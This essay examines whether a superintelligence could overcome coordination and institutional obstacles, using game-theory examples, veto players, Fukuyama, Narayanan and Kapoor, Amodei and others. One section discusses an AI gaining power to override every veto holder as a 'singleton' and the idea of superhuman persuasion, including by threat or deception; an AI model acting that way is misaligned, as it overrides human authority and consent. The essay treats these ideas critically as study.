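# Would a superintelligence solve coordination and institutional problems? The "magic" objection and the replies to it

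## The question and the terms it needs

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI system that would outdo whole organisations of people at nearly all intellectual work. Forecasts of what it would bring often include things that people already know how to do but have not done, such as providing clean drinking water. Engineers understand pumps, pipes and treatment plants very well, yet many cities still lack safe water. An engineer at a leading AI company suggested in a presentation that advanced AI would soon be able to supply it to struggling cities in the developing world. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama replied in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, an essay of October 2025, that the knowledge already exists and the obstacle is political and social. Would a superintelligence change anything for such a city?

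The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words. One person may picture a machine that answers questions while another pictures one that runs a city, and they can argue for a long time without disputing the same claim.

### What counts as a superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as intelligent as a median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity, so a program that excels in one field, such as the protein-folding system AlphaFold, does not qualify. The report compares an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The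 ASI would reliably beat them, and would do it perhaps ten times faster. The humans are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't build an ASI first and hand it the problem. Millions of copies of one AI working in parallel can qualify as a single ASI.

The imaginary experts are "well coordinated", so none of them goes on strike, holds out for a better price or waits for a colleague to pay first. A machine that beats them has shown how well it can handle a problem when everyone is working toward the same goal, which is not the case in the city.

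The phrase "virtually all tasks" can also mislead. If getting an unpopular water charge through a hostile council counts as a task, then a superintelligence does it better than any political party by definition, which settles the dispute without evidence. It is safer to define a superintelligence as an AI system, or a collective of AI systems, that outperforms human groups at nearly all cognitive tasks. This leaves open what it could achieve when the outcome depends on other people's consent.

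Genewein and colleagues themselves warn that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. One limit they list is time, because economies and societies are too complex to simulate with enough precision. An ASI would have to experiment on real ones and wait for the results, however fast it could think. But they concede that such general limits seldom show whether a particular feat is possible, so citing them does little to support either side.

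### Knowing, influencing and deciding

Some critics would drop the word "superintelligence". In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the concept incoherent as people usually conceive it. They prefer to divide "intelligence" into capability and power, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). That distinction is useful, but power probably needs to be divided further, into the ability to get people to act and the right to decide for them, because different people often hold the two.

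For the city, this gives three abilities: knowing what to do, getting people to do it, and having the authority to decide. A consulting engineer may have a perfect plan for the waterworks but no influence over anyone. A popular preacher may be able to bring half the city into the streets but know nothing about water treatment. The mayor may know little and persuade nobody, but her signature still makes the contract valid. People who talk about a system "smart enough to solve the water problem" often start with the engineer's ability and then assume the other two without argument.

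The line between knowing and influencing blurs. Genewein and colleagues discuss "oracles", systems that would answer questions at a superhuman level without pursuing goals of their own. They point out that an oracle that stays in contact with its users is still an agent whose actions consist of text, and that even the aim of predicting well could give it an incentive to steer people towards questions with predictable answers. They also expect that an AI politician might be able to talk to every voter in a fairly literal sense, which would give it much more influence than a human politician can have.

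Authority is harder to acquire in this way. However persuasive the adviser is, households are not bound by the water charge it recommends until the body that sets the charge adopts it. An AI system could be given the power to set the charge, much as a city hands the running of its pipes to a utility, but the people who now hold that power would have to transfer it. Even then, a good plan would not settle the question of legitimacy, which is whether residents have reason to accept the system's decisions as binding on them.

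### Four towns on a river

In a coordination problem, people acting separately reach a result that is worse for all of them than one they could reach together. Suppose that four towns share a river and each lets its sewage run into it. A clean-up costs the town that carries it out $10 million and brings each of the four towns, itself included, a benefit worth $4 million.

| Towns that clean up | Each town that pays | Each town that does not | All four together |
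|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 4 | 6 | – | 24 |

A town that pays alone gets back 4 of its 10 and loses 6. If all four pay, each gets back 16 and gains 6. But a town always does better by not paying, however many others pay. If *k* of the other towns pay, it ends with 4*k* by not paying and 4(*k* + 1) − 10, or 4*k* − 6, by paying. When all three others pay, for example, it ends with 12 if it doesn't pay and 6 if it does. So no town pays and each ends with 0, although each would have gained 6 if all had paid.

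The councils already have the information they need. Each can draw up the table itself, so a cleverer adviser who drew it up again would not change its decision. An invention could help by making clean-ups cheaper. If the cost fell below 4, each town would gain by cleaning up on its own, and the problem would disappear. The trap exists only while the cost is between 4, the benefit to the town that pays, and 16, the total benefit to all four towns.

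The other solution is a river board that can fine towns. If the fine for not cleaning up is 7, each town does better by 1 if it cleans up, whatever its neighbours do, and if every town cleans up, the board collects no fines. A superintelligence might well supply the cheap filter. It might also design the board, but the towns would still have to set up the board and submit to it.

### Institutions, bottlenecks and veto holders

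An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and enforcement that determines who may do what. The river board is one, as are courts, regulators and peer review in science. The board has a rule (clean up or pay), roles (an inspector, a treasurer) and a way to collect from a town that doesn't want to pay. It also outlasts the people who staff it, so a town can spend five years building a treatment plant and count on the fine still being in force at the end.

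Technical success can leave an institutional problem unsolved. In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper (2025) gives the example of nuclear technology, which can reliably produce energy or destroy cities, as its users intend. He attributes the continuing danger of nuclear war to institutions.

A bottleneck is the step that limits the speed or output of a whole process, however fast the other steps become. If a waterworks takes a month to design and two years to license, a faster designer can save at most a month. Genewein and colleagues, writing about obstacles to AI progress itself, say it is hard to tell in advance which bottlenecks will halt progress for years and which are frictions that only slow it. The same uncertainty applies to a city's waterworks, because its licence may be delayed or never granted.

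Often that is because somebody has refused. A veto holder is a person or body whose consent is needed for a change. The idea comes from political science, where George Tsebelis defined the "veto player" in a 1995 article, *Decision Making in Political Systems*. He counts a collective body, such as a parliament, as agreeing when a majority of it votes in favor. *Veto Players*, a textbook chapter by Scott Gehlbach, distinguishes vetoes that a constitution grants, for instance to a president, from those that arise out of politics, as when a party joins a governing coalition and can then block what its partners want.

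In his later book *Veto Players*, Tsebelis argues that change gets harder as the number of veto players grows or as their views move further apart. Each of them must prefer a proposal to the status quo for it to pass, so each additional player with different wishes rules out some proposals. A superintelligence could presumably search the remaining proposals better than any human negotiator. But if none remain, somebody has to change their mind, lose the veto, or receive something extra in return for agreeing.

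### Why a known remedy goes unused

The river can stand for three different failures, and the numbers need only slight changes to show them.

With the numbers above, the towns fail because no council trusts the others to do their part. Each would gladly sign a pact to pay if the other three pay, since that is worth 6 to it and the present state is worth nothing. But each also knows that once three plants are running, the fourth town does better by not building its own. Even a council that fully trusted its neighbours would be tempted to do this, so the towns need binding promises.

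If one town is moved up to the spring, above all the sewage, no clean-up benefits it. If all four pay, the three lower towns still gain 6 each and the upper town loses 10. The four together would be 8 better off, but the upper town would refuse because it loses by the arrangement, even if every promise in the valley were reliable. The lower towns could pay the upper town to agree. Its clean-up is worth 12 to them and costs it 10, so any payment between those figures leaves everyone better off. But bargaining over the payment can fail in several ways, and more intelligence would help with some of them more than others.

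The final case returns to the original numbers. All four councils are honest and willing, but an international border crosses the river. No court has jurisdiction on both sides, no inspector from one country may fine a town in the other, and the mayors have no power to sign a treaty. No one is entitled to decide, even though there is no opponent to win over and no loser to compensate.

A real city can have all these problems at once. Households may refuse to pay higher bills until the water is clean, while the utility cannot afford to clean it until they pay. A contractor may make its money from emergency repairs to the old pipes. The ministry and the council may each claim the right to set the charge. Buying off the contractor would not settle who sets the charge, and a court ruling on that question would not make households trust the utility. So the answer to "could AI solve the coordination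 problem?" may differ for each of the city's problems.

### Four positions

The workaround reply is that a superintelligence would find a way past institutional bottlenecks, because enough competence can overcome most of them. The magic objection is that this reply includes no mechanism and just assumes that capability replaces institutional change. A more modest hope is that AI will make agreement easier by helping people find, draft and monitor bargains within existing institutions. The most pessimistic view is that capable AI will slow or degrade the social processes people now use to settle things, such as courts, science and public administration.

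Someone can hold more than one of these views, for example by expecting AI to help four towns write a treaty but also to make the courts that enforce treaties work worse. People also disagree about timing. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into real use, including the changes in habits, organisations and law that such use requires. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the pace at which people, organisations and institutions adapt limits the speed of diffusion, so a sudden jump in AI's capabilities need not have sudden effects.

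Being able to solve a problem is also different from being willing or permitted to. Suppose a superintelligence could work out a settlement for the river that all four towns would sign. If the upper town owns the system and has told it to keep the town's costs down, it may never offer the settlement. Its training may have given it aims unrelated to rivers, or its developer may forbid it to take part in politics. And a system that had the right plan for the city's water, and was willing to carry it out, might still have no legal power to raise a charge or dig up a street.

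## The case that a superintelligence would get round the bottlenecks

Casper claims that AI safety is a neverending institutional problem. When *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* was discussed on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers write, a reader doubted that people would still face today's coordination problems once they had systems "vastly more competent than humans". The reader argued that if people manage to control powerful AI, or to align it (give it aims that match their own), they will have far more capable help with every treaty and every agency. If they fail, humans will no longer be running the institutions. In both cases, the present struggle would last a few decades at most, while humanity hands over to some successor, perhaps AI systems or people with enhanced intelligence.

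Casper took this to assume that ordinary institutions would, or should, lose control to a small regime. He thought that unlikely, and he worried that people could use the idea to justify harmful actions. The reader denied assuming it. The reader thought most coordination problems are things people can "solve by being smarter", and that they could do so honestly and with less harm than past methods caused, but did not expect events to go that well. The reader accepted that some challenges one might call institutional would remain. But the internet and mass democracy have already forced governments to change how they operate, and the reader thought much smarter systems would change them again, until most present complaints about institutions were out of date.

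This is plausible as a guess about the long run, but it leaves open how the change would happen. Being smarter could help in at least four ways, each only under certain conditions.

### Doing the work without the institution

A superintelligence might make a bad institution unnecessary instead of fixing it. If a city's utility never delivers clean water, households could use filters instead, provided they were cheap enough. AI makes this possible for more institutions because so much of what they provide is expert labour. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload could fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. If prices fell that far, a household could afford AI that does the work of a water chemist or a lawyer.

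*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) gives some evidence that AI already gets round institutions. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote it for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, as a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. They had looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, in fields such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still ran on decades-old statistical methods. When hospitals tried a newer tool meant to warn of sepsis, it missed two-thirds of the cases. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that concern for safety slows the adoption of AI wherever mistakes could do serious harm.

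The AI Futures Project answers that these are the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones determine the pace of adoption. A hospital needs meetings, a contract worth millions and staff training before it installs a sepsis tool, but a doctor needs only a browser to get a second opinion from a chatbot. The reply cites one survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another, from 2024, in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Often their hospital or law firm had not decided to adopt AI, and some users were breaking company policy.

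Figures like these count everyone who has used a tool, however rarely. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about an August 2024 survey, in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI but that use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance. It mentions the suspicion, which the US government denies, that officials got the April 2025 tariff formula from a chatbot, which could have taken a single session. This limited point seems right, since a short consultation can matter a great deal.

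The doctors' example is also limited because a doctor who consults ChatGPT still needs her licence, and the pharmacy still requires her signature. Doctors who used the chatbot bypassed the hospital's purchasing committee, but not the medical board, the insurer or the drug regulator. Working without an institution succeeds when the institution is merely slow or bad at a job that others are free to do. It helps much less when people need the institution's consent, or when the job is to restrain somebody. Kitchen filters would clean the water people drink, but they wouldn't stop the four towns from putting their sewage in the river.

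### Persuading or advising the people who decide

If a plan needs official approval, a superintelligence could try to get it. The AI Futures Project thinks three groups of adopters matter most: the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies' own research faces little regulation, so they could immediately use AI there to build better AI. Once they had a superintelligence, they could use it to tackle their other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Officials already take advice from AI. In a survey of government employees that the reply cites, 51% used it daily or several times a week.

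The AI Futures Project sees no reason to think that persuasive ability stops at the human level, though experiments would have to show how far a machine could outdo a practised human persuader. It points out that someone who had met only the people of one village could hardly have predicted anyone as persuasive as Ronald Reagan.

The 2025 LessWrong post *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* argues more broadly that a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics, but that a feeling that something is impossible is weak evidence that it is, because some humans already do things most people would have called impossible. Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken, can name the country after seeing a picture for a tenth of a second. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew a nineteen-foot panorama of New York after twenty minutes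 in a helicopter. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen has played ten opponents at once blindfolded.

Two more of the post's examples are closer to politics. Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering by telephone. The drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran his empire from prison. Readers of the post objected to both. Guzmán arrived in prison with money and connections, his associates brought suitcases of cash to bribe the staff, and his brother ran the business while he was inside. If the police had the robbers surrounded, surrender was probably their best choice, so Voss may have persuaded them to act in their own interest.

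One reader offered a better example: Sergey Nechayev, a Russian revolutionary who won over his prison guards with propaganda and used them to contact a terrorist group outside. Another argued that the post's examples understate the case, because each person had one rare skill, while an AI system might have all of them and run in as many copies as its hardware allows. That is a fair extension, but most of the skills would be of little use to a mayor with a hostile council, and having several of them would not by itself put a person in power.

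Voss's case helps show which people a persuader can win over. An official who blocks a new water main because she misunderstands the risk is in the same position as the robbers, and good advice gives her a reason to change her mind. But a contractor who lives on emergency repairs to the old pipes understands the new main and opposes it because it would ruin him. A persuader would have to buy him off, threaten him or deceive him, and threats and deception are not advice. An honest adviser can therefore succeed only if the people who decide are mistaken about their interests or somebody can afford to buy them off.

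### Designing better rules

A superintelligence could also look for rules under which people who pursue their own interests end up with a good result. The river board's fine of 7 was a simple example. A superintelligence that was much better at designing such rules could search thousands of variants, check for loopholes before anyone used them and work out which version the upper town might accept.

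Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such knowledge could grow very fast. Learning how people respond to an economic policy usually requires trying it on them, and societies rightly limit how quickly that can be done. The AI Futures Project treats this limit as a matter of data efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets out of each observation. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. Future AI might need fewer examples than present AI, or even fewer than people do. The AI Futures Project adds that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, from which a good enough learner might extract something about society.

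The general point about data efficiency is sound, but the argument from conversations is weaker. Conversations record how people talk under current rules and contain little about how four particular towns would behave under a board that doesn't exist yet. A council that can delay building its plant for five years won't reveal whether it was bluffing until the five years are over. A more efficient learner would need fewer such trials, but it would still have to wait for the results of those it needed.

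The towns would still have to adopt the new board under the old rules. So the route works only if there is a design that everyone with a veto would accept, and the people adopting it have the authority to do so.

### Gaining enough power to impose a result

A system strong enough to overrule every veto holder would not need a design they all accept. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent threats to its own position and control the main features of its territory. A democratic world government, a dictatorship or a dominant AI could each be a singleton. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses whether the first project to build a superintelligence might get far enough ahead of its rivals to form one.

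*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) gives a reason why someone might hope for this. Moloch, the name of an ancient god, is Alexander's term for the force that seems to keep people in situations they all hate. He imagines a country with two rules: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. Every citizen would like to stop, but the others would kill the first one who did.

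Alexander also imagines rats that arrive on an island full of food and spend their days composing music and making art. They breed until the island can feed no more. A sect that gives up art to search for food then loses fewer of its young than the others. After some generations no rat makes art, and any sect that took it up again would die out. He finds the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops and tax competition between governments. People compete for one thing, and some get ahead by sacrificing something else they value. The rest must copy them or lose, and everyone ends up about where they started, but without the thing they sacrificed.

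Nobody inside such a competition can end it alone. Alexander concludes that only something above all the competitors could, and he hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values, which he calls a "Gardener". A king who protected one country from competition would not be enough, because rivals abroad could still overtake it. An older objection is that kings are never really above the competition, because they depend on generals and tax collectors and must keep outbidding rivals for their loyalty. A superintelligence that could do the work of the generals and tax collectors itself would escape this dependence, which makes the argument stronger for AI than for a king. It also makes the prospect more frightening, since nobody could restrain such a ruler by refusing to work for it, and its power alone would not give anyone a reason to accept its decisions.

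Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on an economics and science blog, calls this picture too pessimistic because it seems to assume that everyone is completely selfish. It suggests that assuming 95% selfishness instead would change a good deal. In the river example, suppose each town values a dollar of its neighbours' benefit at five cents. A clean-up costs a town 10 and brings it 4. It also brings the other three towns 12 in total, which the town counts as 0.6, so it sees a benefit of only 4.6 and still won't clean up. To break even, it would have to value its neighbours' dollars at fifty cents. But if one clean-up brought 4 each to more than thirty other towns, five cents would be enough. A little kindness can therefore end a trap when each good act helps many people, and Alexander's conclusion that only a Gardener could do it is too strong.

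Casper also raises a historical objection to the prospect of a singleton. He notes that nuclear weapons could have allowed a form of global control in the 1940s, but no nation achieved it. He adds that power is embedded in structures that resist overthrow and that transformative technologies have tended to spread. The comparison is imperfect, because a superintelligence could perhaps run courts and collect taxes as well as threaten cities. Still, to impose a good result on the world, one system or coalition would need a large lead over all others, enough time to use it, and aims that the rest of humanity could accept. The LessWrong reader who answered Casper had good reason to insist that the workaround reply does not depend on a singleton.

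### Amodei's slower version

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a more qualified account in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs in millions of copies. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world in days and the idea that social factors and the need for data would leave it little to add. He proposes asking how much extra intelligence helps with a given task and what limits its returns, and he lists five limiting factors.

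| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | Could intelligence get round it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Partly, by finding experiments that don't need live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists lack results from larger accelerators | Partly, by building the instruments |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems defy long-range prediction | He names no specific way round |
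| Constraints from humans | Trial regulations, habits, the behaviour of governments | Partly, and within ethical limits |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | No |

He generally expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, and intelligence to find more and more ways round them, though they never quite disappear. His examples of ways round the human constraints come from medicine. AI might help to improve the clinical trial system, help to set up jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, or advance the science until fewer trials are necessary. He assumes that a well-aligned system would not want to break the law or harm people, so he leaves out some of the shortcuts that a less scrupulous one might take.

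Amodei is most confident about biology, where he thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is less sure about economic growth in poor countries, partly because of corruption, and he sees no strong reason to think AI will inherently advance peace or democracy. For Fukuyama's city, this suggests that water treatment might become much cheaper within a few years, but reforming the utility would take longer, perhaps far longer.

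The account is more careful than the LessWrong comment, and it names mechanisms. But it gives no estimate of how fast the human constraints would yield, so it is hard to test. Its medical examples also favour its case, because patients, doctors and drug companies all want treatments that work. Even in medicine, a jurisdiction with lighter rules exists only if some government has agreed to create it.

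### Why skill at politics may not be enough

Supporters of the workaround reply can fairly say that politics is a cognitive task like any other. People get better at it with practice, and some are much better than others. A superintelligence would therefore probably outdo people at forming coalitions and timing votes, even if the definition of superintelligence doesn't guarantee it.

But a better player may still lose, because the result also depends on what each side starts with. A chess master with only a king and two pawns can lose to a beginner who has all his pieces. If the contractor's friends hold three of the five seats on the city council and nobody can afford to buy them off, the best negotiator in the world may have to wait for an election. Superior skill would help the negotiator choose the right moment and avoid wasting effort before then, but it would not provide a majority.

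The opponents may have a superintelligence too. If the price of AI falls as Genewein and colleagues expect, it will fall for the contractor as well as the mayor. They note that in adversarial fields such as cyber-defence, cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use much more of it, and that such contests may require the most advanced models. If a campaign could telephone every voter, software would soon screen the calls. The side with the larger computing budget might then have the advantage, as the side with the larger legal budget often does now.

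Greater capability can help both sides even when their systems are equally matched. When both sides could gain from a deal that neither has noticed, two excellent negotiators are more likely to find it than two mediocre ones. In the river example, the systems would see at once that the lower towns should pay the upper town to clean up. They would still have to divide the gain of 2. Each system would try to get as much of it as possible for its own client and might find it worthwhile to hold out.

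## The objection that capability does not replace institutional change

Step by step, the magic objection to the workaround reply goes roughly like this:

1. Many known remedies go unused because people's interests conflict or because nobody has the authority to act, even though somebody knows what to do.
2. Greater intelligence improves what a system knows and can devise. It does not by itself change anyone's interests or give anyone authority.
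3. The obstacles therefore remain until somebody changes the interests, the rules or the people in charge.
4. The workaround reply does not explain how a superintelligence would bring such a change about.
5. So the reply gives no reason to expect that a superintelligence would overcome the obstacles.

This conclusion is only about the quality of an argument. A superintelligence might still overcome the obstacles in a way its supporters have not described. Critics who say it could not have to show that no method would work, which is much harder than showing that nobody has named one.

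Few critics defend every step. Fukuyama argues mainly that conflicting interests block known remedies, and he also draws the stronger conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the gap between what a system can do and what a society changes. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, makes the charge of magic and applies it to bureaucracy. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, uses games to argue that intelligence often matters less than resources.

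### Who blocks a new water system

Fukuyama argues that a lack of cognitive ability can't be the main thing holding back economic growth, because people today collectively have more of it than ever. This inference is weak, since the world also generates more electricity than ever, and many places would still grow faster with more of it. His argument about physical products is more convincing. Designers try something, watch it fail and change it, and he doubts that any amount of intelligence could replace this trial and error. He thinks software has misled people about this, because a program that works for one user can reach millions without anyone having to build much that is new.

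The water example is different because the technology already exists. Households don't want higher bills, unionised workers at the water authority don't want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners don't want crews digging up the streets. The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes to pay for the system. In many poor countries, "water mafias" buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and use violence against anyone who interferes.

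All of these people may fully understand the plan. Even a household that would gladly pay more for clean water can reasonably refuse if it suspects the money will disappear.

A good adviser could still help with several of these obstacles. It could organise the digging so that each street closes for two days instead of two months, or find the finance minister a loan that the new revenue would repay. It might also plan for the workforce to shrink through retirement, so that nobody loses a job. A competent consultant would already attempt all this, and a superintelligence would presumably do it better. The armed resellers are harder to deal with because, like the contractor who lives on emergency repairs, they profit from the problem. Somebody has to pay them off or send police they can't bribe.

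Fukuyama concludes that a superintelligent machine might understand these problems but would have "no way of overcoming them". He adds that what people lack is an implementation plan for the particular city. These statements are hard to reconcile, since a superintelligence would make plans better than anyone. He probably means that the hard part is carrying out the plan. If so, his conclusion depends on assuming that the machine can only advise and that nobody with power takes its advice.

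A reader of the essay suggested that public pressure could also overcome the obstacles. In this view, people who have had enough eventually force their governments to act, and the internet has made them less patient by showing them how others live. This does happen, but it works by shifting power, which does not depend much on how clever anyone's adviser is.

### From a capable model to a changed organisation

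*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, extends the argument to the whole economy. It separates the invention of new AI methods from the development of products that use them, and both from adoption and diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think it will change society the way electricity and the internet did, over decades and through changes that people make. They count those as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

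Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path into four stages. The examples in the table come from a talk by Narayanan with the same title as the essay. The obstacles come from the essay and from a guide to it that the two published in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of a model | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers' habit of crowding round popular ideas |
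| Products | An AI code editor | Making the product reliable, and learning what organisations know but have never written down |
| Early use | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning new habits, and learning to avoid the risks |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations and laws, which often need many people to act together |

Electrification is their main historical case. They cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric dynamos had no visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, reorganised the work, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them.

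The comparison with AI is useful, but factory owners had to learn by experiment how to rearrange their factories for electricity, whereas a superintelligence could at least propose a layout. AI might shorten a similar delay considerably if much of the 40 years was spent discovering what to do. It would help less if owners spent most of that time waiting to write off buildings they had already paid for.

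The guide also gives figures on how slowly people adopt AI tools they already have. It cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The AI Futures Project's figure of 76% came from a different survey, with a broader question about clinical decisions. Both surveys are now old, and together they mostly show how much the results depend on the wording of the question.

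Another figure in the guide partly counts against its thesis. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Their use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. The obstacle was human habit, not the model, yet a change to the product removed much of it at once.

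The central claim of Narayanan and Kapoor's framework is that many limits on the power of AI systems are external to those systems, so AI cannot overcome them simply by improving its own technical design. This could mean that redesigning a model does not itself amend a law or retrain a workforce, which is true and may be why the guide says that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological". It could also mean that a better-designed model would be no better at getting people to amend the law or retrain the workforce. That is a prediction, and it needs evidence for each kind of obstacle. GPT-5's model switcher shows that better design can overcome some external obstacles, but it only had to spare users a choice, and they had no reason to resist.

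The guide also says that the limits *should* be external. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their framework as a prescription as well as a prediction, and want people to keep control over what AI may do. But people can remove any limit they maintain by choice, so this part of the prediction depends on politics.

### Air traffic control

The guide's example of an institution that cannot reform itself is air traffic control, which it describes as stuck with mid-twentieth-century technology even though the costs have become obvious. It covers the example in one sentence and doesn't explain the delay. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2024 that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had rated 51 of its 138 air traffic control systems as unsustainable. The FAA did not expect to finish replacing some of the most worrying systems for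 at least ten years.

Ignorance of better technology explains little of this. Engineers have to replace the equipment while thousands of aircraft depend on it, and must first prove that each new part is safe. Congress funds the work, mostly one year at a time.

Some improvements also give the airlines a coordination problem much like that of the four towns. Aircraft can now find their position by satellite navigation, which is more precise than radar, and broadcast it. But an airline that fitted the transmitters early paid for them at once and gained little until most other aircraft had them too. In 2010 the FAA ruled that aircraft in most busy airspace must have them by January 2020.

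The rule's success complicates the lesson, because the FAA overcame the obstacle by using its authority over every airline. Even so, nearly ten years passed between the order and the deadline. A superintelligence might have designed a cheaper transmitter or drafted the rule faster, but it could not have issued the rule unless somebody had given it the FAA's powers.

### Positions that no player can win

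In 2008, before the present AI boom, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticised what he called "thinkism", the belief that a great enough intelligence could solve problems such as ageing by thought alone, without the slow experiments that reveal how cells behave. Kelly was writing about missing data more than about vetoes, so his argument doesn't cover a city with a water mafia. He later added that there was no agreed definition of general intelligence. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence is a free lunch* replies that human IQ could provide one, though it would stop being useful well before superintelligence. It also remarks in passing that people with high IQs don't run the world.

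Hoel's essay on no-win scenarios develops that remark. Hoel supposes a machine a hundred times smarter than a human at everything humans do. He argues that even this machine would lose at chess if it had only a king and pawns. He also thinks a great human player with a 30-second head start would probably beat it consistently at the strategy game StarCraft, because thinking a hundred times faster would not make its game run a hundred times faster.

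Hoel argues that as games become more complicated, prediction gets harder and numbers, positions and resources matter more. His extreme case is a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent has to defeat all of humanity. He asks how the agent could succeed if it can't predict next week's weather.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that people can't predict the weather far ahead, but they cope by finding ways to handle whatever comes. An expert pinball player likewise keeps the ball where he can control it and avoids the parts of the table where its path becomes chaotic. So a negotiator doesn't have to forecast a council's vote if she can arrange for either result to help her.

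Conquering the world is also a poor model of a water project. Hoel's machine acts alone against a united humanity, whereas the mayor of a struggling city has allies as well as opponents, and an adviser can work for her. One of Hoel's readers thought a lone conqueror was a poor model even of dangerous AI, because people might hand their decisions over to it. And Hoel's games cannot show how often a mayor starts from a hopeless position.

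### Choices with no best answer

Farrell and Shalizi raise the "magic" objection against people who expect AI to replace civil servants. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they describe a conversation with someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US federal administration. One of them asked whether firing large numbers of expert employees would harm national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the positions anyway. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a philosophical paper, discusses a similar proposal to make climate change worse for now in order to build a superintelligence that will solve it. The paper concludes that the risk isn't justified, because there is too little reason to believe that such a machine is close.

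Farrell and Shalizi's main argument is about goals that conflict inside a single organisation. The Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s, had to choose between spending money where it would do most to revive the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. Similarly, a water utility can repair leaks in rich districts, which raises revenue, or extend its pipes to a slum whose residents can pay very little. An optimiser needs somebody to specify how much one goal is worth in terms of the other. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht's remark that "you can't optimize a trade-off". They add that officials face such choices at every level of a bureaucracy, so a leader can't settle them all in advance.

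The objectors are right that there is often no correct answer for a better thinker to find. Human officials face the same problem and usually settle for something good enough, which a machine could also do. It could also make the choice less painful, for example by finding a cheaper way to lay pipes so that a utility can serve two districts on the same budget. That would still leave open who is entitled to choose, and the utility's customers may care about that more than about the quality of the reasoning.

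Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that today's language models or their near successors will make such trade-offs more reliably than groups of people do. Even if they are right, their doubt is about those systems and has no bearing on a superintelligence.

### A water authority that did change

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that intelligence alone is not enough. Even Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* accepts this, though it argues that AI could make governments smarter and institutions more responsive than anything people have built in over 2,000 years of democracy. Fukuyama makes the much stronger claim that a machine would have no way of overcoming the obstacles, so the history of a city that did overcome them is a fair test.

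In 1993, after decades of war and Khmer Rouge rule, Phnom Penh, the capital of Cambodia, had one of the worst water systems in Asia. By the figures usually given, the water authority lost about 72% of its water to leaks and theft, and its pipes reached about a quarter of the city. By around 2010 it was losing about 6% and serving more than 90% of the city. These figures come largely from the authority itself and the development agencies that financed it, so they may overstate the improvement somewhat, but the change is too large for exaggeration alone to explain it. The lower losses meant the authority could charge for more than three times as much of the water it treated.

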